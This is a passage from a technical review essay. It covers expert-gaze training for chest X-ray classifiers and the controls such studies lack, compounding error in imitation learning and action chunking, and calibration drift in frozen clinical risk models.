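At Emory, every panel's gain in macro F1 remained significant after correction for 35 comparisons. The average gain from a single reader was not significant, and neither was any individual reader's gain. The confidence interval for the gain from all eight readers is 4.6 to 10.2 points. It reflects variation between training runs, which all used the same 80 X-rays and the same eight readers, so different X-rays or readers could give a result outside it.

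The gain also depended heavily on the type of network. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, gained 7.8 to 14.8 points with all eight readers. The vision transformer, which compares patches from across the whole image, fell from 24.5 to 17.1. Swin, a related design, had the best baseline and stayed at 38, but its results became erratic from run to run. Kittisut and colleagues suspect that 80 source images are too few for transformers.

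Pooled gaze roughly halved the calibration error on the simpler question of whether an X-ray is abnormal at all. However, about 90% of the test X-rays are abnormal, so a model could get a calibration error of zero by giving every patient that same probability. That constant prediction gets a Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, of 0.087, where lower is better. The baseline got 0.103 and the panels between 0.085 and 0.087, so gaze improved the probabilities from worse than a constant guess to about as good as one. For the four grades, calibration error fell only from 0.301 to between 0.275 and 0.294.

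### What GazeRIB leaves open

Kittisut and colleagues do not report a control using random masks of equal area. This is a serious gap, because hiding random parts of training images is a common way to stop a network from memorising them. With data from all eight readers, the network trained on about 71 versions of each X-ray, each with different parts blacked out. Some of the gain could come from this variety, regardless of where the readers looked.

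Kittisut and colleagues acknowledge that they retrained the whole network only for the gaze-trained models, so those models also differ from the baseline in more than gaze. The single-reader models had the whole network retrained too but gained only 1.87 points, so retraining probably doesn't explain the panels' advantage unless it needs more images to work.

The gain may well depend on having more images, and here the volume of training data rises with the number of readers. The networks trained in batches of 32, so one pass through a single reader's images is about 22 updates, and one pass through all eight readers' images is about 178. Training stopped according to progress over six passes, which gave the eight-reader models far more updates in which to improve. In the middle of the table, though, five radiologists supplied 68% more images than three residents, yet the gain was slightly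 smaller, so more images are not always better. This comparison doesn't show whether three readers beat one because they looked at different things or because they produced three times as many images.

Two further experiments could settle most of this. One would train on 71 randomly masked copies of each X-ray. The other would draw about 700 masks from all eight readers and compare them with 700 from one reader.

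### Gains that had other causes

In *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (2024), Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues reran well-known experiments with privileged information and found that many of the gains shrank or had another explanation, which is a reason to insist on such controls.

They started with generalized distillation, in which a student model learns from the soft labels of a better-informed teacher. In one of the original experiments, each case has 50 random numbers as its input. The label depends on whether a weighted sum of these numbers, plus some noise, is above zero. The privileged information is the sum without the noise, so the teacher is told almost the whole answer. Provodin and colleagues repeated the experiment with more training cases and measured accuracy:

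| Training cases | Without privileged information | Distilled student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The teacher's help added eight points with 200 cases but made no difference with 2,000. In a second experiment, where the teacher was told which three of the 50 numbers mattered, the student's lead of 0.96 to 0.84 disappeared by 5,000 cases. The student did learn something from the teacher, but it could have learned the same thing from a larger amount of ordinary data.

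In other experiments the privileged information did nothing at all:

- **Too little training.** A student that saw only shrunken images of handwritten digits did better with a teacher that saw them at full size. The original experiment stopped after 50 passes through the data. When Provodin and colleagues let all models train longer, the lead disappeared.
- **A teacher with nothing to teach.** In an experiment with a robot arm, they replaced the teacher's predictions with zeros, and the student did best of all. The original code had pushed the teacher's predictions towards zero, and this alone had improved the student.
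- **A change of design.** A method called TRAM trains part of a network alongside a branch that sees the privileged information and later discards that branch. Feeding the branch zeros worked just as well, so the benefit came from the branch and not from the information.

Linear regression is a simple example of how useful information can fail to pass from teacher to student. Suppose the teacher sees both the ordinary and the privileged inputs, and the student, which sees only the ordinary ones, is then fitted by least squares to the teacher's predictions for the same cases. The teacher's errors are uncorrelated with every input it used, including all of the student's, so fitting the student to those predictions gives exactly the same weights as fitting it to the labels, however much better the teacher is.

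Provodin and colleagues also tried both methods on four real datasets. They trained small neural networks to predict purchases, heart disease, dangerous asteroids, and smoking or drinking. The scores for purchases and heart disease are AUROC, converted from the rescaled version the researchers report, and the scores for the other two are accuracy.

| Task | Without privileged information | Distilled student | TRAM | Teacher |
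|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat purchases | 0.816 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.866 |
| Heart disease | 0.808 | 0.806 | 0.808 | 0.837 |
| Hazardous asteroids | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0.914 |
| Smoking or drinking | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.665 | 0.731 |

The teacher did best on every task, so the extra information was useful to a model that had it, but the students did not benefit. The privileged information in these datasets, such as a shopper's clicks or a patient's age and income, did not record an expert at work. The datasets were also large, with about 90,000 asteroid records and 900,000 medical ones. The results are a strong reason not to assume that a better-informed teacher produces a better student, but they are much weaker evidence about gaze recordings on 80 X-rays. Provodin and colleagues do not rule out that such transfer can work.

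### Newer methods and their controls

Some later papers report much larger gains. *PULSE* (Zhao, Pendiyala and colleagues, 2025) trained a stress detector for wearable devices. The privileged information was skin conductance, which rises with sweating and is a direct sign of stress but is awkward to measure in daily life. The finished detector used only heart signals, movement and skin temperature. Each test was on a person left out of training. In a dataset of 15 people, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.994, compared with 0.963 without the teacher. In another dataset of 36 people, the figures were 0.965 and 0.827.

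The detector even beat a version that kept the skin sensor, which scored 0.983 and 0.835. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the frozen teacher stopped the student from overfitting to individual people. If so, part of the gain comes from how the student was trained, and a teacher fed with noise, which they didn't test, might have provided some of it. Their closest test to a control used a teacher with a heart signal, which is less informative about stress. It raised AUROC only from 0.949 to 0.956 for students without that type of heart sensor. This suggests that the content of the skin signal mattered, though that signal came from the wearer's body and involved no expertise.

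Giving a teacher model extra data helps the student only if the teacher learns something useful from it. *Privileged Contrastive Pretraining for Multimodal Affect Modelling* (Pinitas, Makantasis and Yannakakis, 2025) trained models to tell from video alone whether a person was highly aroused. The teachers also had other data, such as heart activity and skin conductance for people in conversation, or the state of the game for people playing one. They first learned to give similar representations to cases with the same label, and then taught the students. Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 65.3% for one-second clips of conversation, and from 65.5% to 69.5% for three-second clips of a running game called *Endless*. In another game, *Pirates!*, the teachers were hardly better than a model trained only on video, and the students gained little or nothing. The comparison used matched baselines and tests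 on new people, but again had no control in which the teacher's signal was meaningless.

In *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes*, Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained *GazeX*, a model with two billion parameters that writes reports on chest X-rays and answers questions about them. They used recordings of five radiologists' gaze to teach it to predict where the radiologists looked and in what order. It answered 65.1% of questions about X-rays correctly, the best overall result among the models they compared. But those models differ in size and training data, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of gaze.

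The team's other tests come closer to showing whether the gaze data helped. The gaze positions GazeX predicted correlated with the radiologists' at about 0.63, compared with 0.44 horizontally and 0.37 vertically for the general-purpose model it was built on, after that model had been trained on boxes around the places the radiologists looked at. This confirms that GazeX learned to imitate gaze, but not that it diagnoses better as a result. The reports also became less accurate when the team removed any of the three gaze-based training tasks. But removing a task also removes training, which could explain the drop, and Lee and colleagues report no version trained on scrambled gaze to rule this out. They intend GazeX for use with a clinician who checks its findings, and their tests don't show that it could report alone.

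### Small and large datasets

The argument for using expert signals is strongest when ordinary data are scarce. Distillation helped most with 200 cases, pooled gaze helped with 80 X-rays, and the stress detector improved on datasets of a few dozen people. A human signal can be worth collecting even if its benefit would disappear with more data, because thousands of expert labels may be impossible to get. But in that case, part of what looks like the radiologist's insight is help finding patterns that the model could also have learned from more X-rays.

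The evidence is less clear on whether the benefit persists in large datasets. Li and colleagues compared their gaze-trained model with MedCLIP when both had 1%, 10% or 100% of the labels in each of the three outside datasets. On CheXpert, which holds 224,316 images, the gaze-trained model's lead fell from 3.7 points of AUROC with 1% of the labels to 2.0 with all of them. On the pneumonia dataset its lead grew from 1.0 to 2.3, and on the pneumothorax dataset from 1.8 to 2.8. These two increases are the opposite of the pattern in Provodin and colleagues' experiments.

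One likely reason is that Li and colleagues froze the representations and used the labels only to train a simple classifier on top, so more labels could do little to fix weaknesses in MedCLIP's representations. If every parameter had been trained on all 224,316 images, the model without gaze might have caught up. The comparison is realistic for a hospital that adapts only the last stage of a ready-made model, but it leaves open whether the radiologists' gaze would still improve the results at a hospital with the data and computers to retrain everything.

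### New hospitals and later years

Kittisut and colleagues tested all 910 models on two outside datasets without changing a parameter, using only the task of detecting whether an X-ray was abnormal. On 6,054 X-ray studies from the SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA collection, part of which comes from Spain, every panel still significantly outperformed the baseline, by 1.9 to 4.2 AUROC points. On 1,938 images from MIMIC-Eye, no panel differed significantly from the baseline, and models trained on one reader's gaze were significantly worse.

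These averages include the transformers that gaze had harmed. The best model with gaze, by AUROC at Emory, was ResNet-18, a small convolutional network trained on all eight readers, and the best without gaze was Swin. ResNet-18 scored 81.9 against Swin's 76.8 on the first outside dataset, and 75.4 against 70.7 on the second. The benefit therefore carried over to both datasets for the right kind of network, but without a random-mask control, it is unclear how much of it came from the readers.

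Of the eight radiologists, the one whose gaze helped most at Emory, with a gain of 3.8 points in macro F1, helped least on both outside datasets, where AUROC was 1.6 and 2.4 points below the baseline. A gain measured where a model was developed can therefore be a poor guide to its gain elsewhere. The studies of stress and arousal tested new people, but only within the same datasets.

A good result at a new hospital is weak evidence of how the system will perform at the same hospital five years later. Moving to a new hospital changes the patients, machines and labelling all at once, whereas over time they change gradually and the right answers can change too. Kittisut and colleagues report calibration only for Emory, so their outside tests also can't show whether the predicted risks were still accurate.

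To test directly whether the experts' signal keeps helping, researchers could freeze two models on launch day, one trained with the signal and one without, and score both every year on new cases from the same hospital. If the gap between them closed, the benefit of the signal would be wearing off. If both got worse and the gap stayed the same, the problem would lie in something the two models share, and collecting more gaze data would not fix it.

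## How small imitation errors grow when the system acts on its own

When a model drives a car, each turn of the wheel changes what the camera records a moment later, whereas a model that misreads an X-ray doesn't change the next patient's image. If the car drifts a little to the left, the next frame shows the road from an angle that was rare in training, so the model's next output is more likely to be wrong.

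The model's own actions cause a covariate shift, which ordinary supervised learning assumes doesn't happen. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed this out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* and showed that errors can compound as a result, and that the worst-case loss grows with the square of the task's length.

### Why the loss can grow with the square of time

Suppose a model imitates an expert driver for *T* steps. In the situations the expert gets into, the model picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step. Suppose also that after its first mistake, the model faces unfamiliar situations and gets every later step wrong.

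1. Step *t* goes well only if the model has made no mistake in steps 1 to *t*. The probability of that is (1 − ε)<sup>*t*</sup>.
2. Step *t* is therefore bad with probability 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>*t*</sup>, which is close to *t*ε as long as *t*ε is small.
3. Adding this up over all the steps gives ε(1 + 2 + … + *T*) = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2, or about *T*²ε/2 bad steps.

If mistakes did not spread, every step would be bad with probability ε, and the expected number would be *T*ε.

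With ε = 0.0001 and *T* = 1,000, a run has about 50 bad steps on average if mistakes spread and 0.1 if they don't. (Without the approximation in the second step, the first figure is 48.) Driving for twice as long nearly quadruples the first number but only doubles the second. The average of 50 doesn't describe a typical run, because about 90% of runs contain no mistakes and the other 10% average around 500 bad steps.

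Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the general bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If the penalty for each step is at most 1, the imitator's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most *T*²ε. This is twice the figure above because ε is now an average over the whole run, so the mistakes may all come early. In the example, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the run is about 10%. If all the risk fell on the first step, a tenth of the runs would be bad from beginning to end, and the average over all runs would be 100 bad steps.

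In most real tasks, a model can recover from a mistake. If it always got back on course after 20 bad steps, the expected number of bad steps would be about 20 × 0.1 = 2. But the model would have to learn how to recover, and an expert who drives well rarely demonstrates that.

A later paper by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell shows this in the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, on a track that floats in space. A simple linear controller learned to steer from a person's recorded laps, using images of 25 by 19 pixels. It kept falling off the track, and more laps from the same driver did not help, because the laps were all much alike and contained almost no recoveries. In *Super Mario Bros.*, where the expert was a planning program, the imitator often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before it reached one, so its recordings never showed how to get free.

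### Labelling the situations the learner gets into

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first model trains on the recordings.
2. The model performs the task itself. For every situation it reaches, the expert supplies the action that would have been right there.
3. These new examples join all the earlier ones, and a new model trains on the whole collection.
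4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a number of rounds, and the designers keep whichever model does best in validation.

The kart controller almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

The growth becomes linear because ε is now the error rate in the situations that the model itself reaches, including unfamiliar ones. The expected number of wrong actions in a run is therefore *T*ε. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The expected total cost of the run is then at most *uT*ε higher than the expert's. With *u* = 20 and the earlier values of ε and *T*, this bound is 2.

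But the bound can still be quadratic, because *u* may be as large as *T* if one wrong turn can send the car over a cliff. Also, the new ε may well be larger than the old one, since the model now has to match the expert in skids and near misses as well as in ordinary driving. A model too simple to do this will still fail, however many rounds it gets.

DAgger also takes up a lot of the expert's time. Each round in the kart experiment used one lap, or about 1,000 images. The controller steered five times a second, so if images were recorded at the same rate, 15 rounds would require about 50 minutes of labelled driving for one track at a fixed speed. The number of rounds needed for the formal guarantee grows roughly in proportion to *uT*.

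Labelling is awkward as well as time-consuming. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) object in *Expert Intervention Learning* that the expert has to label situations that neither an expert nor a good learner would ever reach. The expert's suggestions also don't move the car, so experts can't feel the effect of their steering, and they respond late and then over-correct. Letting the expert take over only when necessary is easier for the expert, and a later section covers that method. Both approaches need an expert present while a half-trained system runs, so neither can work from an archive of old recordings.

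### When plain copying is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, under certain conditions, the error of behaviour cloning does not grow quadratically with the length of the task. For a long time, researchers usually concluded from the earlier theory that it does, and that only access to the expert during training can prevent this.

The older argument starts from the error rate per step. It multiplies by *T* to get the chance of a mistake somewhere in the run, and by *T* again for the steps that the mistake spoils. Foster and colleagues work with whole runs instead. Their model trains with the logarithmic loss, another name for cross-entropy. The chance that a run contains any departure from the expert is then at most a constant times

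ln|Π| / *n*

where *n* is the number of complete demonstrations and |Π| is the number of different policies (rules for choosing actions) that the model could have learned. The length of the run does not appear. One departure can spoil at most *T* steps, so the expected loss grows in proportion to *T* rather than *T*². If only the final outcome counts, such as whether a parcel arrived, the loss doesn't grow with the length of the task at all.

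The result holds only if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the model can represent the expert's policy exactly, and all time steps share one set of parameters. With separate parameters for each step, the quadratic growth returns. When all three conditions hold, and without further assumptions about the policies, even being able to consult the expert can't improve on the guarantee.

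Human experts don't fit the first two conditions well. People act differently on different days, and Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is in general unavoidable when experts act partly at random, although growth becomes linear again if mistakes are easy enough to recover from. The second condition fails whenever the expert uses information that the sensors don't capture, such as a siren that the driver hears.

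The experts in their experiments were programs trained by reinforcement learning to control a simulated walking robot and play an Atari game. With rewards rescaled to make long and short tasks comparable, the walking robot's shortfall did not change as the task got longer, and the game-player's shrank slightly. This agrees with the theory, but these experts were much closer to its assumptions than a person would be. The kart controller was probably far from those assumptions, because a linear formula applied to a tiny image is unlikely to capture how a person steers. That may be part of the reason more laps didn't help.

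### Steering angles and other continuous actions

The theory so far counts each action as right or wrong. That makes sense for a choice between "brake" and "drive on", but a steering angle is continuous, and an imitator will almost never reproduce it exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that a model can come very close to the expert's action everywhere and still have an error rate of 100% by this count. ε is then 1, which makes the bound *T*²ε useless. With continuous actions, the outcome depends on whether small deviations die out or grow.

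One might expect them to die out in a stable system, where the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially with time. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this isn't guaranteed. A simplified version of their construction shows why. Two numbers, *p* and *q*, describe the state of a machine, and the controller adds a correction *u* to *p* at each step. The machine is one of two kinds, and the learner doesn't know which:

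| | Next value of *p* | Next value of *q* |
|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 1.5*p* + 0.75*q* + *u* | −0.75*p* |
| Machine B | −0.875*p* + 0.75*q* + *u* | 0 |

With no controller (*u* = 0), both machines settle to zero. Machine A does so because a positive *p* makes *q* negative, and *q* then pulls *p* back down.

In every demonstration *p* starts at zero, and the expert keeps it there by setting *u* = −0.75*q*. The recordings are therefore identical for the two machines, and they contain nothing about how the expert would respond to *p*. A smooth imitator that copies them ends up, close to the demonstrations, with

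*u* = *a* · *p* − 0.75*q*

where *a* is a guess. The term −0.75*q* cancels the influence of *q*, so the next value of *p* is (1.5 + *a*)*p* in machine A and (*a* − 0.875)*p* in machine B. No value of *a* makes both factors smaller than 1 in size. The best compromise, *a* = −0.3125, gives 1.1875 and −1.1875, and an error of 0.001 in *p* then grows to almost 1 within 40 steps. The imitator has copied the half of the expert's behaviour that cancels machine A's natural stability, without the other half that replaces it.

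The full proof adds an earlier stage of the task that no learner can master perfectly from *n* demonstrations. This stage causes the first small error in *p*. Let ε now be the smallest average deviation from the expert's actions that a learner can achieve in the situations the expert encounters. When the imitator acts on its own, the error is at least a constant times 1.05<sup>*T*</sup>ε, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the imitator is. Growth of 5% per step is a factor of about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. A robot that receives 20 commands a second takes 200 steps in ten seconds.

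This is a worst case. It means that such systems exist, not that every robot arm is one. But the result holds for any method that learns only from the recordings, including methods that know what the task rewards, as long as four conditions hold:

- The learner doesn't know how the system responds to actions and can't experiment with it.
- The imitator chooses its action from the current state alone.
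- The action changes smoothly with the state.
- Any randomness in the action is the same in every state.

Each condition suggests a way to avoid the exponential growth. A learner that knew how the system responds could restrict itself to controllers that keep the system stable. An imitator with a memory could try one action, measure the response and work out which machine it is controlling. Controllers that change abruptly between nearby states, or whose randomness depends on the state, can also avoid the growth in this particular construction, though Simchowitz and colleagues don't prove that they are safe in general. Even plain behaviour cloning avoids the exponential growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path.

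The problem is worse in systems that are unstable without a controller, where the error can double at every step. No algorithm or type of policy can prevent this using ordinary demonstrations alone.

In simulations of their difficult stable system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that during training, the imitator's error on held-out expert data fell while its error when acting on its own rose. Choosing the model with the lowest held-out error would therefore have meant choosing one of the worst at acting on its own.

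### Committing to several actions at once

Most current robot models use action chunking, which means they predict a sequence of actions from one observation and carry out all or part of it before using the next. Acting without new camera input for half a second can help because the trouble in the example above came from the imitator's own reactions to small errors. During a chunk it doesn't react, so a stable system has time to settle.

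Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, turned this idea into a guarantee. If the system is stable without feedback and the chunks are long enough, the error in operation is at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, and the constant doesn't grow with *T*. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the quantities that describe the system's stability, so the chunks need not be very long. The guarantee doesn't apply if the robot predicts ten actions but executes only the first, because it has to carry out the chunks. The proof also assumes that the learned policy would be stable on some model of the system, though that model may be inaccurate.

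Robot arms often meet the stability requirement because the learned model only specifies where the hand should go, and a fast conventional controller moves it there. Zhang and colleagues tested chunking on Tool Hang, a difficult simulated robot-arm task from the Robomimic set. The expert was a trained program without randomness or memory, and the imitator received the complete state of the simulation. Executing slightly longer chunks still raised success sharply, so chunking can help even when there are no human quirks to imitate and no information is missing. Chunking failed badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is unstable without feedback.

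One recommendation for unstable systems is to change the demonstrations. While the expert acts, a computer adds random noise to the commands sent to the machine but records the commands the expert intended. The noise pushes the machine slightly off course, so the demonstrations show how the expert brings it back. About half the demonstrations stay free of noise so that the model also learns the normal path. The resulting bound grows in proportion to *T* instead of exponentially. On HalfCheetah, this method did about as well as DAgger without the expert having to label the learner's own runs.

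The experts in these tests were again programs. A human driver might well start to drive differently if the steering wheel moved at random, and Zhang and colleagues concede that such noise may be unsuitable for very delicate work. Still, the method is attractive for a system that will later run alone, because the recordings show how the expert recovers from disturbances.

### Old observations and random delays

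Other researchers had suggested that chunking might work because it captures the smooth, connected way people move, reduces the number of decisions where an error can occur, or teaches the network better representations. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) tested these ideas with a "delayed" policy. Like an ordinary policy, it chooses a new action at every step, so it makes just as many decisions and never commits to a sequence. But it bases each action on an observation from several steps earlier.

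They trained on human demonstrations from Robomimic and Libero, another collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task. Libero-90 is a set of 90 Libero tasks. The table gives success rates in percent for the chunk length or delay that worked best.

| Tasks | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delays | Several chunking networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
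| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 94.1 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 | 90.6 |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 98.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 | 88.3 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 41.5 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 | 87.6 |

The delayed policy beat chunking on Libero-90, so committing to a sequence can't be what improves performance there. Lazzati and colleagues give two reasons why an old observation can be better than a fresh one.

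When human demonstrators reached the handle of a drawer, they paused for several steps before pulling. The picture hardly changes during the pause, so a policy that uses only the current picture learns to wait with some probability and otherwise pull. An older picture, from when the hand was still approaching, is a better guide to when the pause should end. Across Libero-90, the observation from ten steps earlier predicted the demonstrators' actions best.

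The second reason is compounding error. The robot's errors build up during a run, so an earlier observation is closer to the training data than the current one. For systems in which disturbances may not die out, Lazzati and colleagues prove that the error of a one-action policy can grow as 2<sup>*T*</sup> over *T* steps. With chunks of *k* actions, or a delay of *k* steps, it grows at most as (*k* + 1)<sup>*T*/*k*</sup>, provided the model predicts the expert's actions well that far ahead. Both methods have the same bound, so chunking has no advantage over a plain delay in this setting.

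On Robomimic, though, a fixed delay did not match chunking, and on Tool Hang it was more than 20 points behind. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to an ensemble effect. A network that predicts 20 actions from each observation also learns to predict each action from 20 different observations, so it resembles an ensemble of 20 predictors. To use the whole ensemble without chunking, they picked a delay at random at every step. This closed most of the gap on Tool Hang, raising the score from 51.6% to 71.8%, compared with 75.2% for chunking. In three tasks on a real robot arm, such as putting a carrot in a bowl, random delays did as well as chunking or better.

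The ensemble explanation is plausible but not settled. Averaging an ensemble's answers usually helps because its members' errors cancel, but averaging the predictions on Tool Hang gave only 42.2%, less than a single fixed delay. The random choice itself seems to matter, and the theory doesn't explain why. An actual ensemble does work, however. When several separately trained networks chose the action together (last column of the table), they more than tripled the success rate of chunking on Transport.

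These findings also depend on how often the robots receive commands, which was 15 to 20 times a second. At 50 to 60 times a second, fixed delays no longer worked as well as chunking, perhaps because people don't adjust their movements that often and successive commands belong together.

Zhang and colleagues consider it essential to act without feedback, while Lazzati and colleagues get similar results from policies that use delayed feedback at every step. Both methods give up quick reactions, so neither can respond to an error it has just made. This does little harm when the task is to move a carrot on a table, but a car that travels at 30 metres a second and acts on half-second-old pictures covers 15 metres before it can respond to a pedestrian.

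### How soon the failure appears

Errors can compound even when the roads, the traffic rules and the model's parameters are all the same as on the last day of training. The 1,000 steps in the worked example take 200 seconds at five steps a second and 50 seconds at 20 steps a second, so a system can fail within minutes of losing the human's help.

Testers can easily miss this in a supervised trial. Suppose a safety driver nudges the car back to the middle of the lane every 100 steps. Each stretch then has about 100² × 0.0001/2 = 0.5 bad steps, or 5 over the whole run, compared with 50 if the car drove alone. The corrections keep the model's errors from building up. Scores on recorded expert data also miss the problem, because the expert makes all the corrections in those recordings. Only complete runs without help can reveal it. In the worked example, where nine runs in ten are flawless, testers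 would need 30 such runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure.

After a failure, a simple check can help distinguish compounding error from a change in the world. The operator puts the car back in the middle of the lane and lets it continue. If its own accumulated errors caused the failure, the car will drive well again for a while, but if the road markings have changed, it will go wrong again at the same place.

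## How an unchanged predictor loses calibration, and how recorded outcomes restore it

A model that estimates patients' risk keeps whatever the experts' labels taught it if its parameters are frozen. It doesn't steer anything, so its errors don't build up within seconds as a driving model's can. But the hospital changes, and over months the model's probabilities can stop matching how often the predicted outcomes occur. Hospitals already record many of these outcomes and can often use them to correct the probabilities without changing the model.

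### Four hospital systems left unchanged

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. All four had met their targets in tests before launch. Kopanitsa excluded any system whose parameters, alert thresholds or intended use changed during the study, so the results show how models perform when nobody repairs them. Each table cell gives the values before launch, in the first six months of use, and after that.

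| System | What it predicts | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 |
| B | Sepsis within 6 to 12 hours | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 |
| C | A diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 |
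| D | A bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 |

System A made 1.24 million predictions for 105,000 patients. In its first six months, AUROC fell by only 0.01, and the confidence intervals before and after launch overlap. But the calibration slope fell clearly, from 1.01 (interval 0.97 to 1.05) to 0.88 (0.82 to 0.94). A hospital that tracked only AUROC would have noticed almost nothing, even though the predicted probabilities had become too extreme. System B had nearly the same results.

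Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails earlier and more consistently than ranking. This holds for the average of the four systems, but not for System D. Its AUROC fell by 0.07 in all, the most of the four, while its calibration slope was still compatible with 1 in the first six months and ended at 0.89, the best of the four. A hospital that tracked only calibration would have been slow to notice that System D's ranking was getting worse.

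### What a lower slope does to a prediction

Slope and intercept describe how predicted risks relate to true ones on the scale of log-odds, where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

logit(*p*<sub>true</sub>) = *a* + *b* · logit(*p*<sub>pred</sub>)

With System A's later values, *b* = 0.71 and *a* = −0.36, a patient with a predicted risk of 80% would have an actual risk of about 65%. The log-odds of 80% are 1.39. Multiplying by 0.71 gives 0.98, and subtracting 0.36 gives 0.62, which corresponds to about 65%. The same steps give about 8% for a predicted risk of 5%. The model would overstate every risk above 22% and understate every risk below it.

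Suppose a ward decides to intervene when a patient's true risk reaches 10%. Van Calster and colleagues explain that this threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one. With these values of *a* and *b*, a true risk of 10% corresponds to a predicted risk of 7%. If the ward keeps intervening only at a predicted 10%, it will miss every patient whose predicted risk is between 7% and 10%.

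The example is only an illustration, because the formula needs *a* and *b* to be estimated together, and Kopanitsa does not say whether they were. Statisticians often estimate the intercept separately, with the slope fixed at 1, to check whether predictions are too high overall. If −0.36 was estimated this way and a typical prediction is about 9%, *a* in the formula should be roughly −1. A predicted 80% would then mean a true risk of about 50%, and a predicted 5% would be slightly too high.

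### Missing and late inputs

Kopanitsa also examined which other changes accompanied worsening calibration. In System A, a rise of one standard deviation in the share of missing inputs went with a fall of 0.42 standard deviations in the calibration slope. The corresponding fall was 0.35 for data that arrived late, 0.18 for changes in how common the outcome was, and 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, for changes in patients' demographics. In System D, which uses measurements from CT and MR scans, the strongest link was with changes in which inputs were available (0.37).

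This is plausibly because the gaps in Systems A and B grew most in recent vital signs, in laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and in fields that staff fill in as they finish a task. If a model receives last night's blood pressure instead of this morning's, it has less information about the patient's current condition. But the frozen parameters give the old reading the same weight as a fresh one, so the predictions come out too extreme. This can happen even if the patients are just like those in the training data.

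Still, these are associations within a single organisation. Missing data and miscalibration increased together, and two things that change steadily over time will correlate even if neither causes the other. A new records system or a shortage of nurses could have affected both. Kopanitsa's combined analysis includes a term for time, but the causes are hard to separate with 18 to 24 monthly readings per system. He also measured changes in the patients from routine records, which may miss how ill they were.

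Because the model is frozen, hospital staff could test this more directly by running it again on old cases with the late values filled in. If its calibration recovered, gaps in the data would be the likely cause, and the best fix would be to repair the data feed.

### Later patients in other studies

Zhan, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients*, tested a model on two groups of patients from the same hospital in Nanjing. The AUROC was 0.91 for 278 patients from the same period as the training data and 0.88 for the next 152 patients. In the later group, the calibration slope was 0.58 and the intercept was −1.23. A slope estimated from 152 patients is imprecise, but the Brier score also rose, from 0.13 in the first group to 0.19 in the second.

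A model that predicts how uncertain cancer patients feel about their illness also performed worse on a later group of patients at the same institution. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Prediction Model for Illness Uncertainty* reports that AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.66 and that the model mainly underestimated risk for patients at low to moderate risk.

Sometimes only the overall level of risk changes. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* calls this level drift, and contrasts it with structural drift, in which the model's weights for its inputs also become wrong. The study used a register of intensive care patients in Silesia from 2010 to 2020. Of 37 risk factors, 15 had a link with death that differed significantly between periods, even after adjustment for the others. A model built from such factors still ranked later patients well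 and kept a calibration slope close to 1, because the changes partly cancelled out, but it predicted too many deaths towards the end of the period.

Other models last longer. Guan and colleagues describe a study of 1.83 million hospital records from Maryland, in which models that predicted death in hospital stayed effective for more than a year after training. Many researchers never check how long their models last. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* reviews ten studies that used one set of children's records from 2010 to 2018, and none of them trained a model on earlier years and tested it on later ones.

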